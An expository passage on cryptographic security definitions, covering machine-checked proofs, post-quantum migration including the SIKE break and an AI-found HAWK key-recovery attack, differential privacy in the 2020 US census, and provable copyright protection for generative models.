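One remedy is to have software check the proofs. Cryptographers often write a long proof as a series of games, each slightly different from the last. In the first step of Shoup's proof for OAEP+, the challenger starts rejecting any ciphertext whose hash value the adversary never asked for. This makes a difference only if she guessed such a value. With 2^30 decryption requests and 128-bit hash values, the chance of that is at most 2^-98. Later steps change other rules until the ciphertext no longer depends on which message the challenger chose. Adding up the differences between games gives a bound on her advantage.

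Tools such as CertiCrypt (2009) and EasyCrypt (2011) represent these games as programs and check every step from one game to the next, so a proof with a missing step doesn't pass. A proof of OCB2 that relied on XEX\* would have had to show that OCB2 respects the restrictions on XEX\*, but OCB2 violates them.

Writing proofs in this form is laborious, and language models may help. In *Scratchy*, Ren, Li and Zhang (2026) gave four models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, ten EasyCrypt proof tasks each. With the best text prompt, 11 of the 40 proof fragments passed the checker. When the models also received a diagram of how the parts of the proof depend on each other, 25 passed. Generic and scrambled diagrams also helped, and 20 fragments passed with the better of the two, so it isn't clear how much the correct structure contributed. The tasks came from EasyCrypt's public files, which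 the models may have seen in training. A model that is often wrong can still be useful here, because the checker rejects its failed attempts. But these models received the statement to prove, so they did not have to decide what security should mean.

Experienced users report trouble with that part of the work. Islam, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Usability of Cryptographic Verification Tools*, surveyed 16 users of Tamarin, ProVerif and similar tools, which analyse whole protocols and assume the encryption inside them is perfect. Users complained about uninformative error messages and proofs that never finished, and they lacked a systematic way to check that a model matched the real protocol. The sample is small, with only 16 responses from about 100 people invited, but the complaint fits the history of SSH.

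A proof checker can't detect such a mismatch, because it checks the proof only against the model. It would have accepted a correct proof for a model of SSH that omits the length field, or for a model of OAEP in which all rejections look alike. It also can't verify that a hardness assumption is true or that a real hash function is close enough to a random oracle.

The definition itself can be empty. Lipton recalls a 1976 talk by Gerry Popek, whose team hoped to prove within two years that an operating system couldn't leak data. Popek wrote down a formula meant to express this. At the talk, Lipton proved that the formula was true of every function, and therefore of every operating system, including those that leak data. A proof checker would have approved Lipton's proof. Popek replied that his team would have to find another formula.

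## Post-quantum migration: guarantees that lapse as attackers improve

OCB2's guarantee failed because its proof was false. A guarantee with a correct proof can also lapse, because it covers only a stated class of adversaries and assumes that some problem is hard. It fails if attackers get machines outside that class or if somebody finds a faster way to solve the problem. Quantum computers threaten RSA, Diffie–Hellman and elliptic-curve cryptography, which together protect most of the internet, in the first way. Cryptographers are replacing these with schemes built on newer problems, but some of those problems have turned out to be easier than the schemes' designers believed.

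### What Shor's algorithm does to RSA

In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor found an algorithm that efficiently factors numbers and finds x from g^x mod p. Cloudflare's *NIST's pleasant post-quantum surprise* (2022) explains that the algorithm would break nearly all deployed public-key cryptography, but it only runs on a quantum computer.

The algorithm turns factoring into the problem of finding a period. When divided by 77, the toy RSA modulus from the voting example, the powers of 2 leave remainders 2, 4, 8, 16, 32, 64, 51, 25 and so on, until 2^30 leaves 1 and the sequence repeats, so the period is 30. Halfway through the period, 2^15 leaves remainder 43, and 43² leaves remainder 1. So 77 divides 43² − 1, which is 42 × 44. It divides neither 42 nor 44 alone, so each must be a multiple of one of its primes, 42 of 7 and 44 of 11. If the period is odd, or the halfway value gives no factor,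 the algorithm starts again with a number other than 2.

An ordinary computer can find the period of a small example by listing powers, but for a 2,048-bit modulus the list would be impossibly long. A quantum computer can put a huge number of exponents x into superposition and compute 2^x mod N for all of them together. Measuring the result immediately would give one random power, which doesn't reveal the period. Shor's algorithm first applies a quantum Fourier transform. If the period is 30, this cancels nearly all outcomes except those close to a multiple of 1/30. The measurement might then give 0.2333, which is about 7/30, and ordinary arithmetic recovers the 30.

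Anyone who knows that 77 is 7 × 11 can work out that the secret exponent is 13 and decrypt the "yes" vote from earlier by computing 31^13 mod 77, which is 3. The theorems about schemes built on factoring are still true. For example, Goldwasser and Micali proved that anyone who can read their ciphertexts can recognise squares modulo N. But a quantum computer could recognise squares, so the theorem no longer gives a reason to think the ciphertexts are safe.

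No existing quantum computer comes close to breaking RSA-2048. According to Cloudflare's *State of the post-quantum Internet in 2025* (2025), the largest number a quantum computer has factored without cheating is 15. The post warns against taking comfort from this because, even by conservative estimates, quantum computers would break RSA-2048 less than three years after they first beat ordinary computers at factoring.

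Estimates of the size of the quantum computer required have also fallen quickly. In 2019 Craig Gidney of Google and Martin Ekerå calculated that 20 million noisy qubits could factor a 2,048-bit number in eight hours. In 2025 Gidney lowered the estimate to fewer than a million qubits running for less than a week, without assuming better hardware. The threat can therefore get closer even when nobody builds a larger quantum computer.

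### Why the proofs had to change too

To be safe against quantum computers, a scheme must use a problem they can't solve, and its reduction must also work when the adversary is a quantum computer, which many older reductions don't.

The reduction for OAEP, for example, keeps a list of every value the adversary has asked the hash functions about. But a hash function is a public program, so someone with a quantum computer can run it on a superposition of all inputs. The quantum random oracle model therefore lets the adversary send such superpositions to the challenger. If the reduction measures a query to record it, it disturbs the query, and the adversary may stop working properly. The reduction can't keep a copy either, because an unknown quantum state can't be copied. The same restriction blocks reductions that save the adversary's state halfway through and run it again from there with different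 answers.

Cryptographers have found substitutes for these techniques. Mark Zhandry showed how a reduction can keep a kind of record of superposed queries without the adversary noticing. The resulting bounds tend to be weaker. For example, if an attack works only when the adversary's hash queries hit one particular 128-bit string, 2^40 ordinary queries give her a 2^-88 chance of success. The same number of quantum queries raises that chance to about 2^-46, because the chance of success in a quantum search grows with the square of the number of queries. PQShield (2026) evaluated ML-KEM, the key-agreement standard formerly called Kyber, and found that the standard's reductions are looser in the quantum model but still give sufficient confidence.

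### Recorded ciphertexts and Mosca's inequality

In a harvest-now-decrypt-later attack, an attacker records encrypted traffic now and waits for a quantum computer. If she gets one in 2036, she can apply Shor's algorithm to the public keys in her recording and read the messages. Upgrading the encryption in 2035 won't prevent this, because it doesn't alter her copy.

Signatures are less urgent to replace, because a forged signature only works on someone who still accepts it. If everyone stops accepting RSA signatures in 2035, the ability to forge them in 2036 is of little use.

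Michele Mosca, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, gave a simple test for whether an organisation is already late. Let x be the number of years its data must stay secret, y the number of years it needs to change its encryption, and z the number of years until somebody can break the old encryption. If

x + y > z

then some data will become readable while it still matters.

Suppose a hospital's records must stay secret for 20 years, the hospital starts changing its systems at the end of 2026 and finishes in four years, and a suitable quantum computer arrives after ten. Since 20 + 4 exceeds 10 by 14, some records will be exposed up to 14 years early. A record sent just before the change is finished, at the end of 2030, should stay secret until 2050, but an attacker can read it from 2036. Even an instant change wouldn't be enough, because the records must stay secret for longer than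 the ten years before the computer arrives.

For a message that only has to stay secret for a day, x is practically zero and the hospital has six years to spare. But four years may be an optimistic estimate of y. The security vendor Qryptonic (2025) cites a NIST white paper for the claim that the change from Triple DES to AES took 23 years. With y = 23, the hospital is late even for these messages.

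Nobody knows z. Cloudflare's *NIST's first post-quantum standards* (2024) mentions a 2023 survey in which more than a quarter of the experts thought a code-breaking quantum computer more likely than not within a decade. The inequality also applies if z is the time until a mathematician breaks the scheme on an ordinary computer, but counting qubits can't track progress towards that, and the warning can be very short.

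### SIKE: a candidate that fell in an hour

In 2016 NIST launched a public competition for schemes that would resist quantum computers, and teams submitted 82. On 13 August 2024 NIST published the first three standards: ML-KEM for agreeing on keys, and ML-DSA and SLH-DSA for signatures.

In July 2022 NIST chose its first four winners and kept four other candidates for further study, including SIKE, a key agreement scheme. Weeks later, researchers broke SIKE completely on a single ordinary computer, as *Post-quantum encryption contender is taken out by single-core PC and 1 hour* reported.

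SIKE's security depended on the difficulty of finding a secret map between two elliptic curves. Each side also had to publish where its secret map sent certain points, so that both could compute the same key. Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru combined these points with a theorem from 1997 to recover the map. Larger keys would not have helped much, since the attack broke even SIKE's largest parameters in less than a day.

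The reduction had correctly shown that breaking SIKE required solving this problem with the extra points. That problem turned out to be easy to solve, even without a quantum computer. The more general problem, in which an attacker sees only the two curves, is still hard as far as anyone knows. NIST's *Nine Candidates Advance to the Third Round of the Additional Digital Signatures* (2026) still included SQIsign, a signature scheme that also uses maps between elliptic curves.

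### HAWK: a hidden symmetry

HAWK, a signature scheme, was on the same list. The holder of a secret key signs messages, and anyone with the public key can check the signatures. In the security game, the adversary collects signatures on messages of her choice and wins if she produces a new valid signature. The HAWK team proved that anyone who wins can solve a problem about lattices, and the proof also holds in the quantum random oracle model.

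A lattice is a regular grid of points, usually in hundreds of dimensions. HAWK uses the simplest grid, the points with whole-number coordinates, but describes it in a way that makes it hard to recognise. In two dimensions, the secret might be the vectors a = (2, 1) and b = (1, 1). The public key gives only the products a·a = 5, a·b = 3 and b·b = 2, which determine the vectors' lengths and the angle between them. An attacker needs two perpendicular combinations of a and b that have length 1. Here a − b and 2b − a work, since their squared lengths are 5 − 2·3 + 2 = 1 and 4·2 − 4·3 + 5 = 1. With these she can construct a key that signs as well as the original. HAWK-512, the smaller version meant for use, uses a grid in 1,024 dimensions, where nobody knows how to find such combinations in a reasonable time.

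HAWK's designers had already revised the assumption once. In 2024 researchers found a symmetry of the lattice, a way of moving the grid onto itself, that solved the problem used in HAWK's proof, so the designers redefined the problem to exclude it. *HAWK: Having Automorphisms Weakens Key*, by van Gent and HAWK co-designer Pulles (2025), then proved that an attacker who knew a suitable symmetry could recover the secret key in at most about the square root of the expected time. The paper left open whether anyone could find such a symmetry from the public key.

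On 28 July 2026 Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found one. HAWK's keys consist of polynomials, and the attack flips the sign of the odd powers, so that 3 + 2X + 5X² becomes 3 − 2X + 5X². Straznickas and Weis, in *HAWK-n Key Recovery Reduces to SVP in Dimension n/2 + 1*, describe the steps:

1. Flipping the signs in the secret key B gives another matrix, τ(B). Some matrix V turns one into the other, with BV = τ(B). V depends on the secret key, but it satisfies linear equations whose coefficients anyone can compute from the public key.
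2. The whole-number solutions of these equations form a new lattice with n dimensions, where the original had 2n. V is one of its shortest vectors.
3. The new lattice has only n + 2 shortest vectors. The attacker finds them all and checks which entries are odd, which singles out V and −V.
4. V gives her the symmetry that van Gent and Pulles had asked for, and their method recovers a working key.

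The hardest step is finding short vectors, and the work this takes grows exponentially with the dimension. For HAWK-512 an existing method needed to search in dimension 513, but the new one only needs 257. The estimated costs of recovering a key, in basic operations, changed as follows:

| Version | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| HAWK-256 | 2^64 | 2^38 |
| HAWK-512 | 2^150 | 2^108 |
| HAWK-1024 | 2^288 | 2^182 |

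Straznickas and Weis recovered a HAWK-256 key in a few hours on one server. The HAWK team had claimed NIST's security levels only for the two larger versions, which still cannot be broken in practice. Even so, the work needed to attack HAWK-512 fell by a factor of about four trillion. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes the result as cutting HAWK's key strength in half. That description fits the dimension of the search, but the exponents in the table fall by between 28% and 41%.

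The search took about 60 hours and $100,000 of computing. The person supervising it had a background in theoretical computer science but wasn't an expert on lattices, and mostly advised on project management. Two copies of the model worked on the decisive idea. One rejected it as infeasible, and the other found a way to make it work.

Human experts had been close. In June, Cong Ling and colleagues had proposed an attack that would break HAWK in polynomial time if four unproved claims about numbers were true. In *On AI & Cryptanalysis*, Saarinen (2026) describes testing that attack with the help of other AI models. A step that should have succeeded fairly often succeeded only 17 times in 2,467 trials at a toy size, and never in 51 trials at twice that size, so the attack isn't polynomial. Saarinen also points out that the HAWK team already knew most of the ingredients of Anthropic's attack.

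HAWK's designers, not NIST, withdrew it on 29 July, the day after the announcement. According to *From HAWK Withdrawal to 7-Round AES* (2026), the team confirmed the attack and explained that restoring HAWK's security would require larger keys, which would eliminate the small size and speed that made it attractive. Anthropic had sent the designers the attack in June, so they had time to consider the decision.

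HAWK's proof is still sound, since it was not meant to show that the underlying problem was hard. The designers had written that their reductions supported the design, while "our cryptanalysis gives us confidence in the robustness of our parameters". Neither that cryptanalysis nor two rounds of expert review had found the symmetry.

### The 2026 results on ML-KEM and ML-DSA

HAWK was only a candidate, whereas ML-KEM already protects a large share of web traffic. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic published four papers on the mathematical problems that the security of ML-KEM and ML-DSA depends on, with results found by unreleased Claude models.

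ML-KEM hides its secrets in linear equations with small errors, like those that protect the key in CKKS. In the plain version of the problem, every equation has its own random coefficients. ML-KEM saves space and time by reusing coefficients. It gets the next equation's coefficients by moving the last number to the front and changing its sign, so (3, 7, 2, 5) becomes (−5, 3, 7, 2). In the smallest version of ML-KEM, 1,024 numbers generate a 512 × 512 table of coefficients that would otherwise need 262,144. Cryptographers call lattices with such patterns structured. The pattern makes the scheme practical, but attackers can also try to exploit it.

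The main paper does exploit it. In the statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *US Tech Giants Back Government Push For Quantum-Safe Security* (2026), Anthropic describes a quantum algorithm that solves some of these problems "asymptotically faster than previously-known methods", but only for keys much larger than anyone uses. At real sizes it is much slower than existing attacks, and Anthropic tried and failed to turn it into a practical threat. Root.cz's *Claude objavil teoretický kvantový útok na mriežkové problémy* adds that the running time is quasi-polynomial if the problems grow in a particular way.

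An asymptotically faster algorithm can be slower in practice. Suppose the old attack takes 2^(n/4) steps and the new one takes 2^((log n)³), with logarithms to base 2.

| n | Old attack | New attack |
|---|---|---|
| 512 | 2^128 | 2^729 |
| 16,384 | 2^4,096 | 2^2,744 |
| 32,768 | 2^8,192 | 2^3,375 |

At n = 512, the new attack is far slower than the old one. It is faster at n = 16,384, but both attacks are then far beyond any computer. Cryptographers would still care, because larger keys become a poorer defence. Doubling the key size used to square the attacker's work, and now it adds much less, as the last row shows. Yet such an attack wouldn't count as a break even under the asymptotic definition of security, because quasi-polynomial time eventually exceeds every polynomial.

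The Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of 21 researchers, assessed the result. The group launched the day before publication, and Anthropic had shown several of its members the findings beforehand. The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Found A Theoretical Weakness In Quantum-Resistant Encryption* reports the group's main conclusions. The attack needs vastly more computation than the best known attacks on the standards, an amount the group called "galactic". Even 2^1000 quantum operations would not be enough for it to break the smallest versions of ML-KEM and ML-DSA. But the group expects improvements soon, and the important question is whether they could ever reduce the computation needed to break the actual standards.

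Anthropic said the result lowered its long-term confidence in structured lattices, but that the other three papers raised its confidence in unstructured ones. It still considers ML-KEM and ML-DSA two of the strongest public-key algorithms available.

Daniel Bernstein had been warning about structure for longer. His cr.yp.to blog (2026) discusses a 2012 paper that claimed "very strong hardness guarantees" for a structured version of the equations. The guarantee is a reduction from ideal lattices, an especially regular kind. Bernstein argues that attacks have since weakened ideal lattices so badly that no expert would now rely on them. If he is right, the reduction has lost its value, but this is not an attack on ML-KEM, because the equations could still be hard even if the ideal-lattice problem is easy. PQShield concluded that attacks using the structure do no better than general ones against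 the lattices ML-KEM uses.

Outsiders will find the new result harder to check than the HAWK attack, because the new algorithm needs a quantum computer that doesn't exist. Anyone can run the HAWK attack on a random key and see whether it finds the secret. It helps that Anthropic published a version of the new result's main claims in Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs. Claims in this area sometimes fail. In August 2026 Daniel Simon, a pioneer of quantum algorithms, announced a polynomial-time quantum algorithm for a problem closely connected to lattices, and Aparna Gupte, Seyoon Ragavan and Zhandry soon published a proof that it doesn't work.

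### Deadlines and progress

The review group advised organisations to continue moving to the new standards, even though a result had lowered confidence in them. The alternative is to stay with RSA and elliptic curves, which a far smaller quantum computer could break.

MeriTalk's *Anthropic Research Reinforces Case for Post-Quantum Migration* and Biometric Update's *Anthropic's findings leave digital identity's post-quantum transition on track* give the main government deadlines. US federal agencies must use post-quantum key agreement on their most important systems by the end of 2030 and post-quantum signatures by the end of 2031, with the rest to follow by 2035. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre recommends finishing initial planning by 2028, moving high-priority systems by 2031 and completing the change by 2035. The centre did not change these dates after Anthropic's announcement.

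On 2 December 2026 the US National Security Agency told operators of national security systems to speed up their migration. CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* reports that the agency cited new discoveries by AI companies as well as quantum computing. The same day, the agency and two other government bodies said in a joint statement that recent AI advances "do not present an immediate and widespread threat" to cryptography. The government hasn't said which discoveries it meant, so outsiders can't tell whether the warning concerned more than Anthropic's published papers.

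The migration is much further along for key agreement than for signatures. Cloudflare, which handles traffic for many websites, reported in October 2025 that most of its human traffic used post-quantum encryption. By December 2026 the figure was 73%, according to Coin Insider's *NSA Urges Faster Shift to Post-Quantum Cryptography*. Cloudflare's *Post-quantum cryptography (PQC)* describes post-quantum signatures between visitors and its servers as still under development. The company aims to finish the whole migration by 2029.

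### Hybrid schemes

Most of this traffic uses a hybrid scheme, in which the two computers run both ML-KEM and an older method, usually the elliptic-curve exchange X25519, and derive the session key from both results. An attacker then has to break both methods. When Google and Cloudflare tried SIKE on real web connections in 2019, they combined it with X25519, so the 2022 attack on SIKE doesn't by itself expose the traffic from that experiment.

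Designers have to combine the two keys carefully. If they use XOR, an X25519 key of 1011 and an ML-KEM key of 0110 give the session key 1101. An eavesdropper who knows only one of the two keys learns nothing about the session key, but a chosen-ciphertext attack can recover it. Call the two challenge ciphertexts c₁ and c₂, and the keys inside them K₁ and K₂. The adversary makes her own ciphertext c₂′, so she knows the key K₂′ inside it. She submits c₁ with c₂′, which the game allows because the pair differs from the challenge. She receives K₁ ⊕ K₂′ and XORs out K₂′ to get K₁. Doing the same on the other side gives her K₂, and therefore the session key, without breaking either component. Designers prevent this by hashing the keys together with the ciphertexts, so that changing either ciphertext produces an unrelated session key.

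Adding X25519 to ML-KEM in a hybrid helps only if somebody breaks ML-KEM before quantum computers arrive. Once they arrive, everything recorded earlier depends on ML-KEM alone. The review group therefore recommends hybrids of schemes built on different mathematics, and asks NIST to standardise more kinds, even if they are less efficient. NIST has already chosen HQC, which uses error-correcting codes instead of lattices, as a second method of key agreement. A hybrid of ML-KEM and HQC would remain secure against a quantum computer even if one of the two were broken.

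### Replaceable algorithms

Engineers can also design for crypto-agility, the ability to replace an algorithm without rebuilding everything around it. This works best for signatures, since people can stop accepting the old ones. It doesn't protect messages that somebody has already recorded, so an organisation with long-lived secrets needs a good algorithm, or a hybrid, from the start.

Replacing an algorithm also creates risks for as long as the old one stays enabled. Two computers that support several algorithms have to agree on one, and an attacker may be able to push them towards the weakest, as the Terrapin attack could with SSH's signature algorithms.

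Some devices can't switch algorithms. For example, a chip may have the public key that verifies its software updates permanently built in, along with the algorithm for checking signatures. In The Block's *NSA urges faster post-quantum shift as crypto weighs Anthropic's lattice research* (2026), the NSA warns that buying such hardware without quantum-resistant protection "could create persistent vulnerabilities and require costly hardware replacement". It makes sense for these devices to use the most cautious assumption available. SLH-DSA relies only on the security of a hash function, so progress in attacking lattice problems would not affect it. Its signatures are at least 7,856 bytes, compared with 2,420 for the smallest version of ML-DSA and 555 for HAWK, but that size is acceptable for a device that checks one signature per software update.

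## Privacy and copyright: definitions for goals that are partly social

People agree that encryption should keep an eavesdropper from learning the message. They agree much less about what violates someone's privacy or what counts as copying a book. Computer scientists have written cryptographic-style definitions for both, but each time they had to accept a weaker goal than the original.

### Why a useful database can't keep Dalenius's promise

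In 1977 the statistician Tore Dalenius proposed that access to a database that publishes statistics should not let anyone learn something about an individual that they couldn't learn without it. Semantic security is the same requirement applied to a ciphertext, and cryptographers can meet it. *Differential Privacy* (Dwork, 2006) proved that a database cannot meet Dalenius's requirement and still be useful.

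Her example is a database that gives the average height of women of each nationality. Suppose the radio host Terry Gross considers her height private, and an adversary knows that she is two inches shorter than the average Lithuanian woman. That fact reveals little by itself, but if the database gives the Lithuanian average as 66 inches, the adversary learns that Gross is 64 inches tall. Gross doesn't have to be in the database for this to happen, so she couldn't have prevented it by refusing to take part.

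The general proof, which Dwork credits jointly to Moni Naor, builds such a hint for any useful database. To make the hint, someone who knows the data uses the database's answers as a key to encrypt a sensitive fact. If the answers to four yes/no questions are 0110 and the sensitive fact is 1011, the hint is their XOR, 1101. If nobody can predict the answers, the hint alone reveals nothing, because every four-bit fact is still possible. Anyone who looks up the answers can compute 1101 ⊕ 0110 and get 1011.

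Real answers are only partly unpredictable, so the proof first condenses them into a shorter string that looks random. The proof still works if the answers are noisy, as long as they stay roughly right, because a method called a fuzzy extractor gets the same string from slightly different versions of them.

This argument doesn't apply to encryption, because the eavesdropper and the recipient are different people and only the recipient has the key. A ciphertext is supposed to be useless to the eavesdropper, so nobody can use it to pass her a secret in this way. With a public database, the adversary is one of the users, so the answers are supposed to be useful to her.

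### Differential privacy

Dwork, Frank McSherry, Kobbi Nissim and Adam Smith developed a more modest promise in 2006. A person may still suffer from what a database reveals, but taking part should make hardly any difference. A randomized procedure K, which takes a dataset and publishes something about it, is ε-differentially private if

Pr[K(D₁) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[K(D₂) ∈ S]

for every set S of possible outputs and every two datasets D₁ and D₂ that differ in one person's data. Suppose ε is 0.1 and an insurer consults the published results before deciding whom to cover. Since e^0.1 is about 1.105, someone who would have had a 2% chance of rejection without taking part has at most a 2.2% chance if she does. This holds whatever else the insurer knows and however much it can compute. Gross's height would still come out, but her own data would not be the cause.

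Randomized response is a survey technique that predates differential privacy but satisfies its definition. A researcher asks people whether they have cheated on their taxes. Each person secretly flips a coin. Those who get heads tell the truth. Those who get tails flip again and say "yes" for heads and "no" for tails. A cheat therefore says "yes" with probability 3/4 and an honest taxpayer with probability 1/4. The probabilities of "no" also differ by a factor of 3, so ε is ln 3, or about 1.1.

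The researcher can still estimate how common cheating is. If a fraction p of the people cheat, she should expect a fraction 1/4 + p/2 to say "yes". If 350 of the 1,000 people say "yes", p is about 2 × (0.35 − 0.25), or 20%. The coin flips add an error of around 3 percentage points, which would shrink to 0.3 points with 100,000 people. Somebody who overhears one person say "yes" learns much less. If the eavesdropper knows that 20% of people cheat, the "yes" should raise their estimate of the probability that this person cheats from 20% to 43%.

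An organization that people trust with their true answers can add noise to the totals instead of to each answer, which is far more accurate. One person changes a count by at most 1, so it's enough to add a random error whose probability falls by a factor of e^ε for each step away from zero. With ε = 0.1 the error is typically about 10, which hardly matters for a city of 100,000 people but makes the count for a block of 20 nearly useless.

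### What the definition leaves open

The theorem holds for any ε, so somebody has to choose its value. Each new statistic also weakens the protection. Ten counts about the same people, each with ε = 0.1, give a combined guarantee of only ε = 1. Statisticians therefore divide a total ε, called the privacy-loss budget, among the statistics they want to publish. The Census Bureau's *Memorandum 2019.25* describes the choice of ε as a spectrum from perfect privacy at ε = 0 to perfect accuracy at ε = ∞.

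Someone also has to decide whose data count as one unit. Dwork points out that the factor grows to e^(cε) for a group of c people. If five members of a family all cheat on their taxes and all answer the survey, the factor of 3 becomes 3^5, or 243. Defining the unit as the household would protect the family better but require more noise.

The guarantee of differential privacy may not match what people mean by privacy. Suppose a differentially private study finds that diabetes is common in a neighborhood, and insurers raise premiums there. A resident who never took part pays more because of what the study suggests about her health. She might well call this a violation of her privacy, but the definition doesn't count it as one because the finding didn't depend on her data. Dwork's stated purpose was to let people publish facts about large groups, and her impossibility proof would also rule out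 any definition that forbade this inference.

### The 2020 census

US law requires the Census Bureau to keep people's answers confidential. In earlier censuses it did this partly by swapping some households' records with those of households elsewhere. According to *Confidentiality Protection in the 2020 US Census of Population and Housing* (2022), the agency decided in 2017 that its older methods would not withstand known attacks. Computers had become faster, and attackers could match census tables against voter lists and commercial data.

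Its replacement was the TopDown Algorithm, described in *The 2020 Census Disclosure Avoidance System TopDown Algorithm* (Abowd, Ashmead and colleagues, 2022). The algorithm adds noise to counts, adjusts the noisy counts until they are consistent, and produces an artificial record for each person and housing unit. The Bureau makes its tables from these records. As a matter of policy, it kept some figures exact, including the state populations that determine seats in Congress, and left them out of the privacy accounting, so the formal guarantee never covered everything the Bureau published.

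In a 2018 test, the Census Bureau used an ε of 0.25. It then released trial versions of the new system's output, and many users objected to the errors. The bureau's *New DAS Phase* attributed the errors that remained in the November 2020 version to the small ε used for the trials and said the bureau would reconsider it. In June 2021 a committee of officials set ε at 19.61 for the data used to draw voting districts. *Disclosure Avoidance System Production Parameters Metrics*, also from the bureau, reports that most of the final increase went to population totals and counts of race by ethnicity, for areas above the smallest blocks.

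These values of ε are easier to interpret as rates of false answers in randomized response. With ε = ln 3, a quarter of the answers are false. A survey with ε = 0.25 would need 44% false answers, while one with ε = 19.61 would need only one in about 330 million, or roughly one in the whole country. The comparison is somewhat unfair, since the Bureau divided its budget among many tables and levels of geography, and each count received only a small part. But an adversary can combine all the tables, and the theorem guarantees almost no protection against her. The data may still be hard to attack in practice, but the evidence for that would have to come from attempted attacks, which is the kind of evidence a formal definition was meant to improve on. *Census TopDown* (2022), a study of the effect on redistricting, calls the system's overall guarantees "poorly understood".

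The loudest critics thought the data had too much noise. Alabama sued to stop the new system, but the case was dropped, and states drew their districts from the noisy data. In October 2025 Senator Jim Banks claimed that the "privacy" formula had given Democrats extra seats in Congress. The formula can't have done this, because the state totals contained no noise. Steven Ruggles, who directs a large population database at the University of Minnesota, told Talking Points Memo (*How a Baseless, Right-Wing Social Media Panic Led to Dramatic Changes*) that getting rid of differential privacy would have no political effect.

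In June 2026 the Department of Commerce's *Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products* (2026) banned noise from all statistical products of the Census Bureau and the Bureau of Economic Analysis. The agencies must instead publish coarser figures or, as a last resort, withhold data. The Census Bureau's *Understanding the New Disclosure Avoidance Policy* (2026) says the ban also covers record swapping and synthetic data. The stated reason is that noise made the statistics less accurate and less trustworthy.

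Without randomness, no useful method can satisfy differential privacy for any ε. Suppose an agency counts the people on a block who receive some benefit and rounds the count to the nearest ten, with 15 rounding up. If an adversary knows the status of everyone on the block except one person, and 14 of the others receive the benefit, a published figure of 20 reveals that the remaining person receives it too. That person's answer changes the probability of publishing 20 from 0 to 1, and no factor e^ε can bound that change. Withholding a figure can also fail if someone can recover it by subtracting the other figures from a published total. Careful statisticians check for such cases, but the order contains no measure of how much protection is enough.

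It will probably also remove a lot of detail. John Abowd, the Census Bureau's chief scientist when it adopted differential privacy, told NPR that most political mapmakers would find coarsened data unusable (*A Trump push to cut 'statistical noise' could mean less data*, 2026). The Bureau accepts that there may be less data on small areas and groups, and plans to publish a trial version for the 2030 census in mid-2027. Its yearly American Community Survey came out six weeks late in 2026. In November, Talking Points Memo's *A Critical Census Bureau Survey Is in Limbo* reported that the next batch had no release date, though the head of the survey had also left.

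Differential privacy made the census dispute more specific. The Bureau had kept its swapping rates secret, so outsiders had no number to object to. With ε and the trial data, they could see how much accuracy was lost to protect privacy, and many of them thought the loss was too great, a judgment that could not be proved or refuted mathematically.

### Near access-freeness

For copyright, too, the first definition compared the real system with one that lacked some data. Generative models, which produce text or images after training on many examples, sometimes reproduce works from their training data. Under US law, a copyright holder who alleges copying must show that the defendant had access to the work and that the result is substantially similar to it. *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models* (Vyas, Kakade and Barak, 2023) therefore compared a model with one that never had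 access to the work.

For each copyrighted work c, let safe_c be a model trained without c. A model p is k-near access-free if, for every prompt x, work c and output y,

p(y | x) ≤ 2^k · safe_c(y | x)

Suppose the safe model has a 10^-12 probability of producing something similar to c by coincidence. If k is 10, the real model's probability of doing so is at most about 10^-9.

Their main algorithm splits the training data into two halves that share no copyrighted work and trains a model on each. For every possible output it takes the smaller of the two models' probabilities, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. If only the first half contains a certain poem, the numbers for one prompt might be these:

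| Output | First model | Second model | Smaller value | Rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A line from the poem | 0.5 | 0.000001 | 0.000001 | 0.000002 |
| An ordinary sentence | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.999998 |
| Another ordinary sentence | 0 | 0.499999 | 0 | 0 |

The first model has memorized the line, but the second model was not trained on it and almost never produces it, so the combined model rarely produces it either. The line is twice as likely under the combined model as under the second model, which corresponds to k = 1. The algorithm works with any training method and, unlike differential privacy, needs no added noise.

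### How a compliant model can copy verbatim

Cohen (2025), in *Blameless Users in a Clean Room*, showed that this definition is too weak. Copyright protects the expression in a work but leaves its ideas free for anyone to use. Cohen's first construction, based on an observation by Thomas Steinke, is a training method that files every work under a description of its ideas. When a prompt matches a description exactly, the model returns the work. For example, a user who asks for rhyming advice about setting out in life and facing fear and loneliness might receive the whole of Dr. Seuss's *Oh, the Places You'll Go!*

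The two-halves algorithm doesn't prevent this. On that prompt, the model trained on the half with the book gives it probability 1 and everything else 0. The other model might give the book probability 10^-30. The smaller value is 10^-30 for the book and 0 for everything else, and rescaling turns 10^-30 into 1. The theorem still holds because k can depend on the prompt. Here k is about 100, and 2^100 times 10^-30 is more than 1, so the bound doesn't limit the book's probability.

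Fixing a small k for all prompts doesn't prevent copying. Suppose the safe model ignores its prompt and returns a random bit, and the real model answers the prompt "17" with the 17th bit of its training data. The real model gives the right bit with probability 1 and the safe model with probability 1/2, so k is only 1. A user can recover a 100-kilobyte book from the training data with 800,000 prompts. With k = 0.1, the model can still return the right bit 53.6% of the time, so the user can recover the book by asking for each bit several thousand times and taking the majority answer.

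The definition limits what one answer can reveal but not what many answers reveal together, because a fixed k adds up quickly. A negligible advantage would stay negligible over many attempts.

Cohen built these models to expose flaws in the definition, and nobody would deploy them. Li, Shen and Kawaguchi tested more realistic models. They used short prompts containing nothing copyrightable to attack image generators protected by a version of the algorithm. When the prompt was a training image's original caption, a single attempt produced an infringing image 0.40% of the time, and repeated attempts raised this to 13.64%. With specially optimized prompts, the rates were 8.52% for a single attempt and 77.36% for repeated attempts. Cohen considers this strong evidence against the algorithm, although the original algorithm's theorem doesn't directly apply to the version they attacked.

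Legal scholars also objected to the premise. Lee, Cooper and Grimmelmann pointed out that someone who copied a work can't defend himself by saying he would otherwise have copied it from another source. Cohen agrees. He thinks any protection the definition offers comes from making similar outputs unlikely, and that the comparison with a model that lacked access to the work has no legal force of its own.

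### Cohen's clean room

No model can stop a determined user from copying, since she can paste in a poem and ask for it back. Cohen therefore tries to protect only users who don't cause the copying themselves. He borrows the "clean room" test from reverse engineering, where a company may describe a competitor's product to a team that has never seen it, and the team builds its own version. Any similarities must then be coincidental.

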